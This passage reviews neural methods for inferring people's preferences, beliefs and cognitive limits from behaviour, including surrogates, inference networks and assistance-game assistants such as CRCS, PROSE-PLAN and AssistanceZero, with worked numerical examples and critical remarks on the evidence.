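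The modeller covers a family by arranging all the quantities she might want to estimate in a grid. Each column is a parameter of the model. The first row holds its basic value, and the other rows describe how experimental conditions change it. A second grid of ones and zeros, called a mask, marks which quantities are free in a particular variant. For a model with six parameters, two conditions and their interaction, the mask has 24 entries, so there are nearly 17 million possible masks. Each simulated data set gets a random mask. The network receives this mask along with the behaviour, the experimental design and the name of the family, and it learns to estimate the free quantities. Training covers only a small share of the masks, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

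The tests used simulated data from three families of response-time models, not discounting models. With the same total number of simulations, the network covering all three families had typical errors 4 to 17 per cent larger than specialised networks, each trained for a single variant. Its posteriors for individual parameters were very similar to theirs, but the relations between parameters were less accurate. A classifier could distinguish the joint posteriors of a network covering one family from those of a specialised network in 67 to 70 per cent of cases, where chance would be 50 per cent.

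The successor, CogFormerV2, covers the billions of variants mentioned in the first section. Huang and colleagues also tested whether it could learn a family of response-time models it had not been trained on, the linear ballistic accumulator. They fine-tuned it with 12.8 million more simulations, less than 7 per cent of the original number. On one variant its typical error fell from 0.228 to 0.171, and it lost no accuracy on the three original families. But across several variants of the new family its error was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for specialised networks.

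In another test, Huang and colleagues kept the part of CogFormerV2 that summarises the data and trained only a new inference network for the attentional drift diffusion model described above. This worked about as well as training both parts from scratch. Neither version could reliably recover the weight that people give to the option they are not looking at. The researchers conclude that this weight could not be identified from the simulated experiment.

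Both systems' estimates still depend on the prior. A researcher can switch parameters on and off, but the simulated values come from distributions chosen before training. *CogFormer* cites other work in which the network receives the prior as an additional input, which would let a clinic specify a prior for its own patients without retraining the network.

### Quantities that change from trial to trial

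The questionnaire models treat k as constant while a person answers, but in tasks where people learn from experience, the quantity of interest changes after every choice. Suppose someone expects 0.5 points from a slot machine and wins 1. A standard learning model with a learning rate of 0.2 moves her expectation by 0.2 of the difference, to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Researchers usually recover the sequence of expectations by fitting the learning rate and then running the model through the person's choices and rewards. This can be very difficult when the likelihood is intractable.

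Pan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, trained a recurrent network called LaseNet to estimate the hidden quantities on each trial directly from choices, rewards and other observable events. Some of these quantities are numbers, such as an expected reward, and others are categories. In one task, people see three coloured arrows and have to work out which colour currently indicates the rewarded direction. Researchers can't always tell from a choice which colour a person is following, because two arrows may point the same way.

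Pan and colleagues tested LaseNet on five cognitive models, three of which have no tractable likelihood. For each model, they simulated up to 9,000 participants with 720 trials each. Training took at most half an hour. The recovered sequences were close to the true ones, and the network's accuracy was competitive with that of the classical methods. They also applied the network to recordings of real mice, whose true hidden states are unknown, and compared the results with those of likelihood-based methods.

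LaseNet reads each sequence both forwards and backwards, so its estimate for the tenth trial also uses later trials. This suits a researcher analysing a finished experiment. An assistant estimating what its user currently expects or wants would have only past behaviour to go on, so its network would have less evidence.

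## Context-dependent choices and movement costs: networks that imitate the cognitive model

An inference network takes a person's behaviour and estimates the preferences behind it. A network can also imitate the cognitive model, taking a preference and a set of options and returning the probability of each choice. Such a network is a surrogate for a cognitive model that is too slow to use directly. The modeller still has to infer the preference, either by using the network's output as the likelihood in Bayes' rule or by searching for the preference that makes the person's choices most probable (maximum likelihood).

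In the example with apples and oranges, the modeller would simulate many people with each value of d, the utility of the apple minus that of the orange, and train the network to predict their choices. The network would learn that the chance of taking the apple is 0.27, 0.50 or 0.73 when d is −1, 0 or 1. The modeller would then use Bayes' rule to compute the posterior from these probabilities, as in the first section.

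### Surrogates and inference networks compared

Inference networks are faster than surrogates for each new person, because a trained inference network returns the posterior in a single pass (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation-Based Inference*). A surrogate gives the probability of the behaviour under one set of hidden quantities, so the modeller still has to try thousands of sets for each person. This is still much faster than running the cognitive model each time. *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models* (Fengler, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an older method that needs 10,000 to 100,000 simulations for every set it tries. The paper's surrogates cut the computing time by up to a factor of a thousand.

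Surrogates make it easier to combine evidence from several choices. If a person's choices are independent once her preferences are known, the probability of all of them is the product of their separate probabilities, so a surrogate trained on single choices can handle 27 answers or 270. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes software for such inference, also points out this advantage. According to *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making*, researchers often have to repeat the inference for different numbers of trials. An inference network, by contrast, must be trained on records of different lengths to handle them. Fengler and colleagues also put their surrogates into hierarchical models like the one used for the discounting questionnaire.

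Multiplying the probabilities of individual choices compounds small errors in them. Suppose a surrogate overstates the probability of every choice by 1 per cent under one preference and is exact under another. After 500 choices, the ratio of the first preference's probability to the second's will be about 145 times its correct value.

A surrogate also makes it easier to change the prior. If a survey shows that 60 per cent of people have d = −1, 30 per cent have d = 0 and 10 per cent have d = 1, the modeller puts the new prior into Bayes' rule, and the posterior after one apple becomes 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19. An inference network trained on equal proportions still returns 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. The modeller could correct these figures by dividing by the old prior and multiplying by the new one, but this becomes unreliable when the new prior favours values that were rare in training. *A Review of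 Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes the same trade-off between fast inference and robustness to a changed prior, and *PriorGuide* (2025) proposes a way to adapt a trained inference network to a new prior when it is used.

A surrogate's errors are easier to see than an inference network's, because a surrogate predicts behaviour. A modeller can compare its predictions with simulations from the cognitive model to find errors in the network, and with real people's choices to find errors in the cognitive model. The modeller has to run an inference network's estimate back through the cognitive model to check it against behaviour.

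### Why a third option can change a choice

A surrogate is useful when the simple formulas for choice fail, such as when people's choices depend on the other options available. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, give the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose Paris, and a travel agent then adds a London trip without coffee. Hardly anybody should want it, since the other London trip is the same but with coffee. Yet adding it might raise the share choosing London with coffee from 30 to 40 per cent. If the same people answered both times, at least 10 per cent of them would have switched from Paris to London with coffee because of an option they did not choose.

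Psychologists call such shifts context effects. They have found these effects in people's choices between gambles and judgements of what they see, and also in jays and honeybees.

The Bradley-Terry model can't produce this reversal. It is the same as the softmax rule from the first section, in which each option has a fixed score and people choose it with a probability proportional to exp(α × score). If 70 per cent of people choose Paris over London with coffee, the exponentials for the two trips are in the ratio 7 to 3. Let the exponential for London without coffee be c on the same scale. When all three trips are offered, the share choosing London with coffee is 3 / (10 + c), which is at most 30 per cent because c can't be negative. Adding an option can only reduce the shares of the others, and it reduces them all by the same proportion.

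An observer who relies on the model will therefore misjudge people's preferences. Suppose that with all three trips on offer, 55 per cent choose Paris, 40 per cent London with coffee and 5 per cent London without. If α is 1, the observer will infer that Paris is worth log(55/40), or 0.32, more than London with coffee. From the choice between two trips, he would have inferred log(70/30), or 0.85. His estimate has fallen by more than half even though nobody's preferences have changed.

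The model is nevertheless widely used. According to *From Weights to Words* (2026), its two-option form is the basis of modern reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. De Peuter and colleagues acknowledge that context effects do not necessarily appear every time a system asks people for their preferences.

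### A cognitive model with stable preferences

De Peuter and colleagues adapt a 2016 model by Andrew Howes and colleagues, in which people's preferences stay fixed but context can reverse their choices because they are unsure what the options are worth. Some researchers have instead taken context effects as evidence that people have no stable preferences, which would leave nothing to infer.

In this model, the chooser estimates the utility of each option, and each estimate equals the true utility plus random noise. She also compares every pair of options on each attribute, such as price or comfort, and notes which is better or whether they are about equal. Some of these comparisons are wrong. She then uses the estimates and comparisons to work out each option's expected utility, and chooses the option with the highest.

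Suppose the utilities of trips follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise in her estimates also has standard deviation 1. She estimates Paris at 0.5 and London with coffee at 0.3. Because the two standard deviations are equal, Bayes' rule halves her estimates, to 0.25 and 0.15, and she chooses Paris.

Now the agent adds London without coffee, which she estimates at 0.2. She also notices that London with coffee is better on one attribute and worse on none, so it must be worth more. Knowing that an option beats another makes it likely to be a good one. Given that London with coffee is worth more than London without, its expected utility rises from 0.15 to 0.53, while Paris stays at 0.25. She now chooses London, although her preferences haven't changed and she has used her information correctly. (The example leaves out comparisons between Paris and London,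 assuming they favour neither.)

The size of the effect depends on how uncertain she is. If the noise in her estimates had a tenth of the variance, the expected utility of London with coffee would be 0.41 and that of Paris 0.45, and she would still choose Paris. An observer can therefore understand her choices only if he estimates her mental limits together with her preferences.

### Building and fitting the surrogate

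Computing the probability of a choice under this model requires two averages, and neither has a usable formula. The chooser has to average over all the sets of options that could have given her these impressions. The observer doesn't see her impressions, so he has to average over all the impressions she might have had.

De Peuter and colleagues trained two networks. The belief network takes the chooser's impressions, preferences and mental limits, and returns the expected utility of each option. It is trained to minimise squared error, so it learns to return the posterior mean. In effect, it is an inference network that stands in for the chooser's own reasoning. The choice network takes the options themselves and the same preferences and limits, and returns the probability of each choice. It learns from choices simulated with the belief network. The choice network is the surrogate, which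 they call CRCS, for Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate.

On gambles, the belief network ranked three options in the same order as the original model in 92 per cent of cases. The surrogate reproduced the original model's range of reversal rates, but responded less than the original to changes in the noise.

For the human datasets, De Peuter and colleagues assumed that utility is a weighted sum of an option's attributes, so a person's preferences are a list of weights. They fitted the surrogate by searching for the weights and mental limits that made the recorded choices most probable. This search can get stuck at a poor solution, so they repeated it from up to 50 starting points.

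Even with the surrogate, the modeller would have to retrain both networks if the range of options changed a great deal. The chooser's own expectations about what options are like are part of the cognitive model, and the belief network learns them from the simulated options.

### Predictions of human choices

De Peuter and colleagues compared CRCS with the Bradley-Terry model and two variants of it. The variant by Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano assumes people look only at the attributes on which the options differ most. The Linear Context Logit (LCL), by Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson, lets the weight of each attribute shift with the average attributes of the available options, and learns these shifts from data. De Peuter and colleagues added the same kind of shift to their surrogate and called the result LC-CRCS.

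In three of the four human datasets, people chose among three hotels, six hypothetical cars or three rental properties. In the other, they judged which of two voting districts was more compact. The table converts the reported penalties into the typical probability, in per cent, that each model gave to the option people chose in held-back data.

| Dataset | Guessing | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
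|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 33.3 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Voting districts | 50.0 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Cars | 16.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| Rental properties | 33.3 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 54.6 |

Bower and Balzano's variant did about as well as the plain Bradley-Terry model. LC-CRCS was significantly better than all three competitors on hotels, districts and properties, but by at most 2.5 percentage points. On cars, LCL did best. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that this is because the belief network had too few sets of cars to learn from. Some attributes depended on the participant, such as the price relative to her income, so the researchers could not generate realistic new sets and had to train the network on the recorded ones.

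The advantage of CRCS was clearer with few answers per person. The property dataset contains between 530 and 1,060 responses from each participant. For 75 participants, a program picked the most informative question, looked up the recorded answer, updated its estimates and repeated this 25 times. From the first answer on, both versions of CRCS predicted the participant's other choices significantly better than the competitors. CRCS starts with context effects built in, while LCL has to learn them from the answers. Pretraining on BEAST similarly helped most when human data were scarce.

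The 25 questions took about 20 hours of computing per participant with CRCS, compared with 8 seconds for Bradley-Terry. LCL took 28 hours, so much of the time must go to searching for the best question with such flexible models and not to the surrogate itself. The procedure would have to be far faster for use in a live conversation.

### Testing the inferred preferences

Better predictions of choices do not guarantee better estimates of preferences. The district dataset allows a separate check of the estimates because small groups of participants had also ranked six sets of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues inferred the weights from the choices between pairs, used them to rank the same districts, and compared the results with the human rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

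| Model | Agreement without constraints | Agreement with constraints on the mental limits or context shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | – |
| Bower and Balzano | 0.22 | – |
| LCL | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| CRCS | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| LC-CRCS | −0.04 | 0.53 |

Without constraints, CRCS predicted choices better than Bradley-Terry but did worse than chance at ordering pairs of districts as people did. De Peuter and colleagues think that participants had different ideas of compactness, and that the flexible models distorted the common weights to fit these differences. They therefore required CRCS to assume almost no errors in comparing attributes and a great deal of noise in estimating utility. With these constraints, it ordered about 81 per cent of the pairs as people did, compared with 58 per cent for Bradley-Terry.

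There are two reasons for some caution about the figure of 0.62. De Peuter and colleagues used one of the six rankings to tune the constraints and also included that ranking in the final average. They also set the noise at about 25, while the noise in their simulated choosers was mostly below 4, so the surrogate was probably extrapolating far beyond its training data. The constraints were reasonable, but the result depends on them more than on the cognitive model alone.

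The paper's remaining three tests use simulated people. In two, a program asked simulated engineers which designs they preferred for the front of a car or for a drainage network, and could recommend good designs after about ten questions. In the third, it learned simulated chemists' preferences about how to synthesise a molecule and found routes that suited them better than a standard planner's. Because the surrogate both generated and interpreted the answers, these tests, like those on simulated gaze, do not show that the method works on real people.

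CRCS also works only for a fixed number of options, so a modeller who wants to add a fourth hotel must train a new surrogate.

### Costs and beliefs behind a movement

Many actions involve choosing from a continuous range rather than a list. Someone throwing a bean bag at a target can aim at any distance, and her aim may show whether she minds overshooting more than falling short, or would rather save effort. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) infer such costs (preferences with the sign reversed) together with a person's beliefs.

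In their cognitive model, the thrower sees the distance s only roughly and combines what she sees with her prior belief about how far away targets usually are. Her throw is also imprecise, so the bag lands at r, somewhere near the point she aims at. She chooses the aim that minimises the average of a cost function ℓ(r, s) over all the places where the target may be and the bag may land. The cost may be the squared error, (r − s)². If effort matters too, it may be

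β (r − s)² + (1 − β) r²,

where β is the weight she gives to accuracy. An asymmetric version penalises overshooting more than undershooting, or the reverse.

For the squared error, with or without effort, a formula gives the best aim. Suppose the thrower doesn't mind effort and expects targets at about 1.5 metres. Her uncertainty is about 15 per cent for her prior belief, 20 per cent for what she sees and 10 per cent for her throw. If a target looks 2 metres away, she aims at 1.65 metres, and if it looks 1 metre away, she aims at 1.29. She overshoots near targets and undershoots far ones because she doesn't fully trust what she sees and shifts her aim towards the distance she expects.

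Most cost functions have no such formula, so the researcher would have to search for the best aim separately for every throw and every set of hidden quantities. In *Inferring perceptual decision making parameters from behavior in production and reproduction tasks*, Neupärtl and Rothkopf (2021) solved up to 123,752 such problems numerically and trained a network on the solutions. Straub and colleagues avoid this step by training the network on the thrower's own cost function. For each simulated thrower, the network proposes an aim, and the program draws possible target positions and landing points, calculates the average cost, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The best aim is by definition the one with the lowest average cost, so the researcher doesn't have to supply the right answers.

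The trained network replaces only the thrower's decision. The researcher then uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to infer the thrower's costs, beliefs and precision from her recorded throws. Training took 10 minutes, and inference for a typical record of 60 trials took 10 seconds. The method requires a model of perception from which the researcher can draw samples. Straub and colleagues' version suits distances, durations and forces, but not directions.

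### Telling costs from beliefs

Straub and colleagues tested recovery on 100 simulated people with 60 trials each. The table shows the typical error in estimates of the distance that a person expects. The true values lay between 2 and 5.

| Cost function | Exact formula | Network | Always guessing 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Squared error plus effort | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
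| Asymmetric squared error | – | 0.58 | 0.87 |

The network did practically as well as the formula where one existed. But when the effort cost was unknown, both estimated the expected distance no better than a constant guess would have. The poor estimates therefore come from how little the behaviour reveals about the expected distance, which is a problem of identifiability.

For example, even a million throws would not distinguish the thrower who expects 1.5 metres from one who expects 1.77 metres and gives accuracy a weight β of 0.9, so that she saves a little effort. The second thrower's higher expectation lengthens her throws by 11 per cent, and her wish to save effort shortens them by 10 per cent. These effects cancel exactly, so both people aim at the same point for every target.

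Straub and colleagues propose varying how clearly people see the target, for example by lowering its contrast. Prior beliefs affect behaviour less when people see the target clearly, while the cost function stays the same. If the uncertainty in what the two throwers see falls from 20 to 10 per cent, the effort-saving one will aim about 5 per cent shorter than the other. In a simulated experiment, 45 trials at each of two levels of clarity gave more certain estimates of both effort cost and expected distance than 90 trials at either level alone. Researchers can also measure the belief or the cost function separately and hold it fixed.

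### Three human datasets

Straub and colleagues applied the method to existing recordings of people throwing bean bags at targets 0.9 to 3.4 metres away, sliding a virtual puck by holding down a button, and producing forces of 10 to 160 newtons. They compared seven cost functions and presented one participant from each task in detail.

The bean bag thrower overshot near targets and undershot far ones. The inferred expected distance was close to the targets' actual average of 2.15 metres, and an asymmetric cost function fitted slightly better than the others. The participant who slid the puck tended to stop it a little short, but her data were not enough to determine which cost function applied or what she expected. In the force task, a cost function that combined error size with effort fitted best. The participant was quite accurate, but the estimate of the force she expected varied greatly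 with the assumed cost function.

Neupärtl and Rothkopf had earlier analysed two people from each of the bean bag and puck experiments, using a model that included effort but no prior belief about distance. One bean bag thrower fell increasingly short as the targets moved further away, which in their model reflected a greater concern with effort. Under Straub and colleagues' model, the person may instead have expected the targets to be nearer. Neither study measured the participants' effort costs independently.

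## Assistants that act on inferred preferences and limits

A researcher can report both explanations for a bean bag thrower's short throws, but an assistant has to decide what to do. Telling the thrower the true distance helps only if she has misjudged it.

### What an assistant gains from a posterior

In the apple and orange example, a person who has taken one apple prefers apples with probability 0.49, prefers oranges with probability 0.18, and is otherwise indifferent. An assistant that must order one piece of fruit for her should choose an apple, which has an expected advantage of 0.31 over an orange. If it could ask her first, her answer would change the order only in the 18 per cent of cases where she prefers oranges, and would save her a loss of 1 each time. Asking is therefore worth 0.18, and the assistant should ask only if the interruption would be a smaller loss to her. After she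 takes a second apple, asking is worth only 0.08.

Sometimes the assistant should wait. Suppose it could order a crate of apples that the shop won't take back. The crate is worth 1 to her if she likes apples better, 0 if she is indifferent and −4 if she prefers oranges. Ordering it would lose her 0.23 on average after one apple and gain her 0.29 after two. The average preference is positive in both cases, so an assistant that kept only this average could not tell when to wait.

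### Assistance games

An assistant could also misuse a correct estimate. If it learned that its user wants coffee every morning and adopted her reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to argue that an assistant's fixed aim should be to maximise its user's reward, even though it must still learn what that reward is. The paper describes this as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

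The game begins with a random draw of the person's preferences, θ, which only she sees. At each step both players see the state of the world and act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because they share the reward, she benefits from teaching the machine and it benefits from learning, so nobody has to program these aims separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine needs only the current state and its posterior over θ to play optimally.

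In their example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she ignored the robot. From that, the robot would infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. When both play optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

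People may act differently when they know an assistant is watching, so a cognitive model of someone choosing alone could lead the assistant to infer the wrong preferences. In a simulated navigation task, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that earned the most reward. They also did best when they modelled the demonstrator as moderately reliable. A robot that models behaviour as random learns nothing from it, and one that models it as perfect can't distinguish between the many preferences that lead to the same best route.

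Assistance games take a lot of computation to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor. It also relaxed the assumption that the person is rational, so a modeller could in principle replace the rational model with a cognitive model that has human limits.

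An assistant with a poor model of the person can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. Assistance based on the correct model of their learning improved results for all four types of suboptimal learner. When the assistant assumed they were nearly optimal, they could end up worse off than with no assistance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change during the game. The assistant sees her action and the reward but never her preference, so it cannot work out what reward a different action would have produced.

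### One detour with two explanations

Suppose a cyclist can ride home by road in 14 minutes or along a canal, normally in 10. This week a closed bridge lengthens the canal route to 18 minutes. She passed a notice about the closure yesterday, but today she turns onto the canal path. She may like the canal enough to accept the extra four minutes, or she may have forgotten about the bridge. An assistant should remind her if she has forgotten, but leave her alone if she is choosing the canal because she likes it.

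Suppose the assistant starts with a 30 per cent probability that she likes the canal, in which case riding there is worth ten extra minutes to her. Otherwise she cares only about time. It also gives a 40 per cent probability that she has forgotten the closure. She takes the canal with probability 0.9 if it seems the better route to her and 0.1 if it doesn't. Once she has turned onto the path, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

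| | Remembers the closure | Has forgotten it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the canal | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Cares only about time | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The probability that she likes the canal is now 0.48. An observer who assumed she remembered the closure would put it at 0.79 and might plan canal routes for her all week.

A reminder saves four minutes if she has forgotten and cares only about time. Even if reading it takes half a minute, she gains 1.3 minutes on average. Steering her onto the road without explanation would leave her worse off by the equivalent of 0.8 minutes on average, because she may enjoy the canal. Her response to the reminder is also evidence of her preference. If she reads it and keeps going, the probability that she likes the canal rises to 0.89.

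### A user with a faulty memory

In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) built an assistant for simulated users who forget. The assistant is given the user's goal, so it infers only what she remembers and how quickly she forgets, not her preferences.

The user moves through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and she has to go to the arm of the T that has the same object. She sees only the squares immediately around her, and earns more the sooner she arrives. At every step, each of her stored sightings of the object may turn blank, with a probability that Zhu and colleagues call the memory decay rate. She then uses Bayes' rule to work out where the goal probably is from what she still remembers, and usually takes the best action given that belief. Losing a sighting also removes the conclusions she drew from it, so the model recomputes her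 belief at each step from everything she still remembers.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to find the best policy for each of eleven decay rates, from 0 to 1. The simulated users compensated for their forgetfulness. With perfect memory, a user glanced at the object and went straight to the correct arm. At a rate of 0.4 she looked for longer, because a single sighting has a 22 per cent chance of surviving three rounds of forgetting. Looking on three steps in a row raises the chance that at least one sighting survives the same delay to 37 per cent. At 0.7 she went back to check the object, and at 1 she guessed without looking. An observer who didn't account for forgetting might conclude that the user who went back liked the bottom room.

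To infer the decay rate, Zhu and colleagues used a particle filter, which represents a posterior by a large set of weighted guesses, called particles. Their filter has two levels. Each outer particle is a possible decay rate, and it has its own set of inner particles, which are possible contents of the user's memory. After each action the filter does the following:

1. It updates every imagined memory, letting sightings fade at the rate of the outer particle it belongs to.
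2. It works out what a user with each memory would believe, and how likely she would be to take the action that the real one took.
3. It gives more weight to the memories and decay rates that made the action likely.

Suppose the user turns back towards the room when the filter gives equal weight to decay rates of 0.1 and 0.7. Of the imagined memories, 10 per cent are blank at the lower rate and 80 per cent at the higher one. A user with a blank memory turns back with probability 0.9, and one who remembers the object does so with probability 0.05. The probability of turning back is therefore 0.135 at the lower rate and 0.73 at the higher, so the weight of the higher rate rises from 50 to 84 per cent. Even if the lower rate is correct, the chance that she has forgotten the object rises from 10 to 67 per cent. The assistant therefore learns from one action both how quickly she forgets and what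 she remembers now.

No inference network is involved. The policies trained in advance supply the likelihood, much as a surrogate does, and the filter does the inference.

Averaged over all eleven decay rates and five random seeds, the error of the posterior mean fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and by 95 per cent within 78. After 100 steps, the error was 0.009. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, which produces similar behaviour. These tests favoured the filter because the simulated users followed exactly the model it assumed, and their true decay rate was always one of its eleven candidates.

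Zhu and colleagues then let an assistant choose between doing nothing, reminding the user of something she had seen, and telling her what to do. A reminder carried a small penalty and an instruction a larger one. The assistant learned to mostly leave alone users with decay rates up to 0.3. It gave moderately forgetful users many more reminders and instructions, often just before the turn that decided the outcome. For users with rates of 0.9 or above, it relied more on instructions, since these users would forget a reminder at once.

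The assistant knew where the goal was. The simulated users always believed its reminders, and they followed its instructions whenever they were uncertain enough. Real people may distrust an assistant or find it annoying. The paper reports which hints the assistant gave and when, but not how much better the users did than with a simpler assistant.

### Suggestions that are hard to judge

A reminder takes a moment to read, but a programmer may need all afternoon to check a rewrite of her program. If she rejects it, she may dislike the new version or may simply not have time to evaluate it. The same three researchers address this problem in a later paper. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that a user accepts a proposal as

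1 / (1 + exp(−κ (ΔV − ρ d²))).

Here ΔV is how much more she values the proposed version than the current one, d is the distance between the two versions, ρ is how much effort it takes her to evaluate distant proposals, and κ is how consistently she responds. This is the softmax rule from the first section with a penalty for distance. Squaring the distance is a modelling choice, and it means that a change twice as large takes four times the effort to check.

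The main test uses a tree-shaped map. From the start, two shared squares lead to four branches of four squares each. Each square stands for a version of a design. The user wants the version at the end of one branch, and the assistant has to discover which branch. It has five proposals and can propose any square. The user moves to the proposed square if she accepts and stays put if she rejects it.

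In the hardest setting reported in detail, ρ is 0.3 and κ is 1. The user's goal is worth 9.5 more to her than the start, but it is six squares away, so the penalty for evaluating it is 10.8 and she accepts it only 21 per cent of the time. The second square of the same branch is worth 5.5 and has an evaluation penalty of 4.8, so she accepts it 67 per cent of the time. From there she accepts the goal 94 per cent of the time. An assistant that knew which branch she wanted would therefore succeed 63 per cent of the time by proposing the second square and then the goal, three times as often as by proposing the goal directly.

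The size of a proposal also affects what the assistant learns from a rejection. Before any proposals, each branch has a 0.25 probability of being the right one. If the user rejects the end of a branch, that branch's probability falls only to 0.21, because she would probably have rejected the proposal even if the branch were right. If she rejects the second square, it falls to 0.10. An assistant that ignored the effort of evaluating proposals would practically rule out the branch after either rejection.

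An assistant may have to make proposals that the user will probably reject in order to learn her evaluation cost, ρ. Zhu and colleagues measure how informative a response is about ρ by its Fisher information, which is high when a small change in ρ would noticeably change the probability of acceptance. Proposals for very small or very large changes are uninformative because, almost regardless of ρ, she accepts a tiny change if she likes it and rejects an enormous one. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative distance, or size of change, is one at which she is more likely to reject than accept. In their example, she accepts half the time at a distance of 2 and only 18 per cent of the time at a distance of 3, but her response at 3 gives three times as much information.

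Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, keeps a posterior over the user's preferred branch, her evaluation cost and her consistency. For each possible first proposal, it updates the posterior on each of the user's two possible responses and finds the best second proposal in each case. It then makes the first proposal with the highest expected value. A second test checks whether planning ahead in this way helps. The test has two goals, with a stepping stone on the way to each, and the assistant can make only two proposals. The user likes both goals, so offering one reveals little about which she prefers, but she dislikes the stepping stone to the goal she likes less. The table gives the percentage of 200 simulated runs that ended at the user's preferred goal.

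| Assistant | Four branches | Two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes at random | 9.5 | 42.5 |
| Picks the best square on average, ignoring evaluation cost | 0 | – |
| Looks one proposal ahead, with the same cost for every user | 20.0 | – |
| Looks one proposal ahead and infers the user's cost | 21.5 | 55.0 |
| Looks two ahead, but ignores what the first response would teach it | 76.5 | 55.5 |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5 | 81.5 |
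| Knows the user's preferences and limits | 99.0 | 99.5 |

With two goals, PROSE-PLAN offered a stepping stone first in every run and succeeded much more often than the other methods. The practical gain was small because the wrong goal was nearly as good as the right one. The average final value was 4.73, compared with 4.54 for the planner that did not account for what it would learn.

With four branches, PROSE-PLAN did more than twice as well as the assistants that looked only one proposal ahead. But the simpler two-step planner, which Zhu and colleagues report in an appendix, beat PROSE-PLAN by 25 percentage points. They explain that real responses on this map are informative anyway, so a planner has little need to anticipate them. That could explain why anticipation didn't help, but not why PROSE-PLAN did worse. The result supports planning ahead with a model of evaluation cost more clearly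 than it supports the full method. At a lower evaluation cost, with ρ at 0.18, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage over the better of the two one-step assistants.

All the users were simulated, and they responded according to the same formula that the assistant used to interpret them. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which programmers struggled with suggestions that were too complex, so there is some human evidence for the general idea. That evidence doesn't establish whether the difficulty grows with the square of some distance, and they expect the right measure of distance to vary from task to task.

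### A test with real users

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested an assistance game with 16 people in Minecraft. Each participant had to build a house from a blueprint that the assistant couldn't see. The assistant had to infer the design, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, from what the participant built.

The assistant's neural network takes the history of both players' actions as input and gives a probability for each type of block at each position. The researchers trained it on games with simulated builders whose designs they knew, using the same −log q penalty as the inference networks in the first section. A second output predicts the person's next action, and a search program uses both outputs during training to plan how to help.

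Laidlaw and colleagues compared simulated builders that maximised reward, imitated recordings of five people, or combined imitation with planning. The reward maximisers predicted human actions poorly and built much faster than people. The pure imitators predicted actions best but finished only 41 per cent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for people. The combined builders predicted actions almost as well as the pure imitators and finished 75 per cent. They also produced the best assistants, while the reward maximisers produced the worst.

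In the study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

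This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from a real person's behaviour and help them. But 16 people is a small sample, and the researchers assigned the goals. That let them check the results, but it meant the assistant inferred what participants had been told to build, not what they personally valued. The assistant did not estimate each participant's memory or evaluation cost, so the two methods by Zhu and colleagues remain untested with people. It also could not ask questions in words, although Laidlaw and colleagues see the incentive to ask as one of the main advantages of assistance games for chatbots.

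### Consent before a decision

In the model of proposals, nothing changes until the user accepts, so she keeps control in that sense. But she can't prevent the assistant from learning about her, since a rejection updates the posterior as much as an acceptance does. PROSE-PLAN may also show her a proposal partly to see how she reacts, and her response to the edit is not evidence of whether she agreed to be tested.

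The problem is sharper when an assistant predicts a person's choice from her gaze before she has made it. She chooses which proposals to accept, but she doesn't choose most of her eye movements and may not know what they reveal. Agreeing to eye tracking for scrolling a page does not mean agreeing to let a shop estimate how much she wants each product. The assistant makes this inference before she can decline a suggestion, so she would have to give or refuse permission beforehand.

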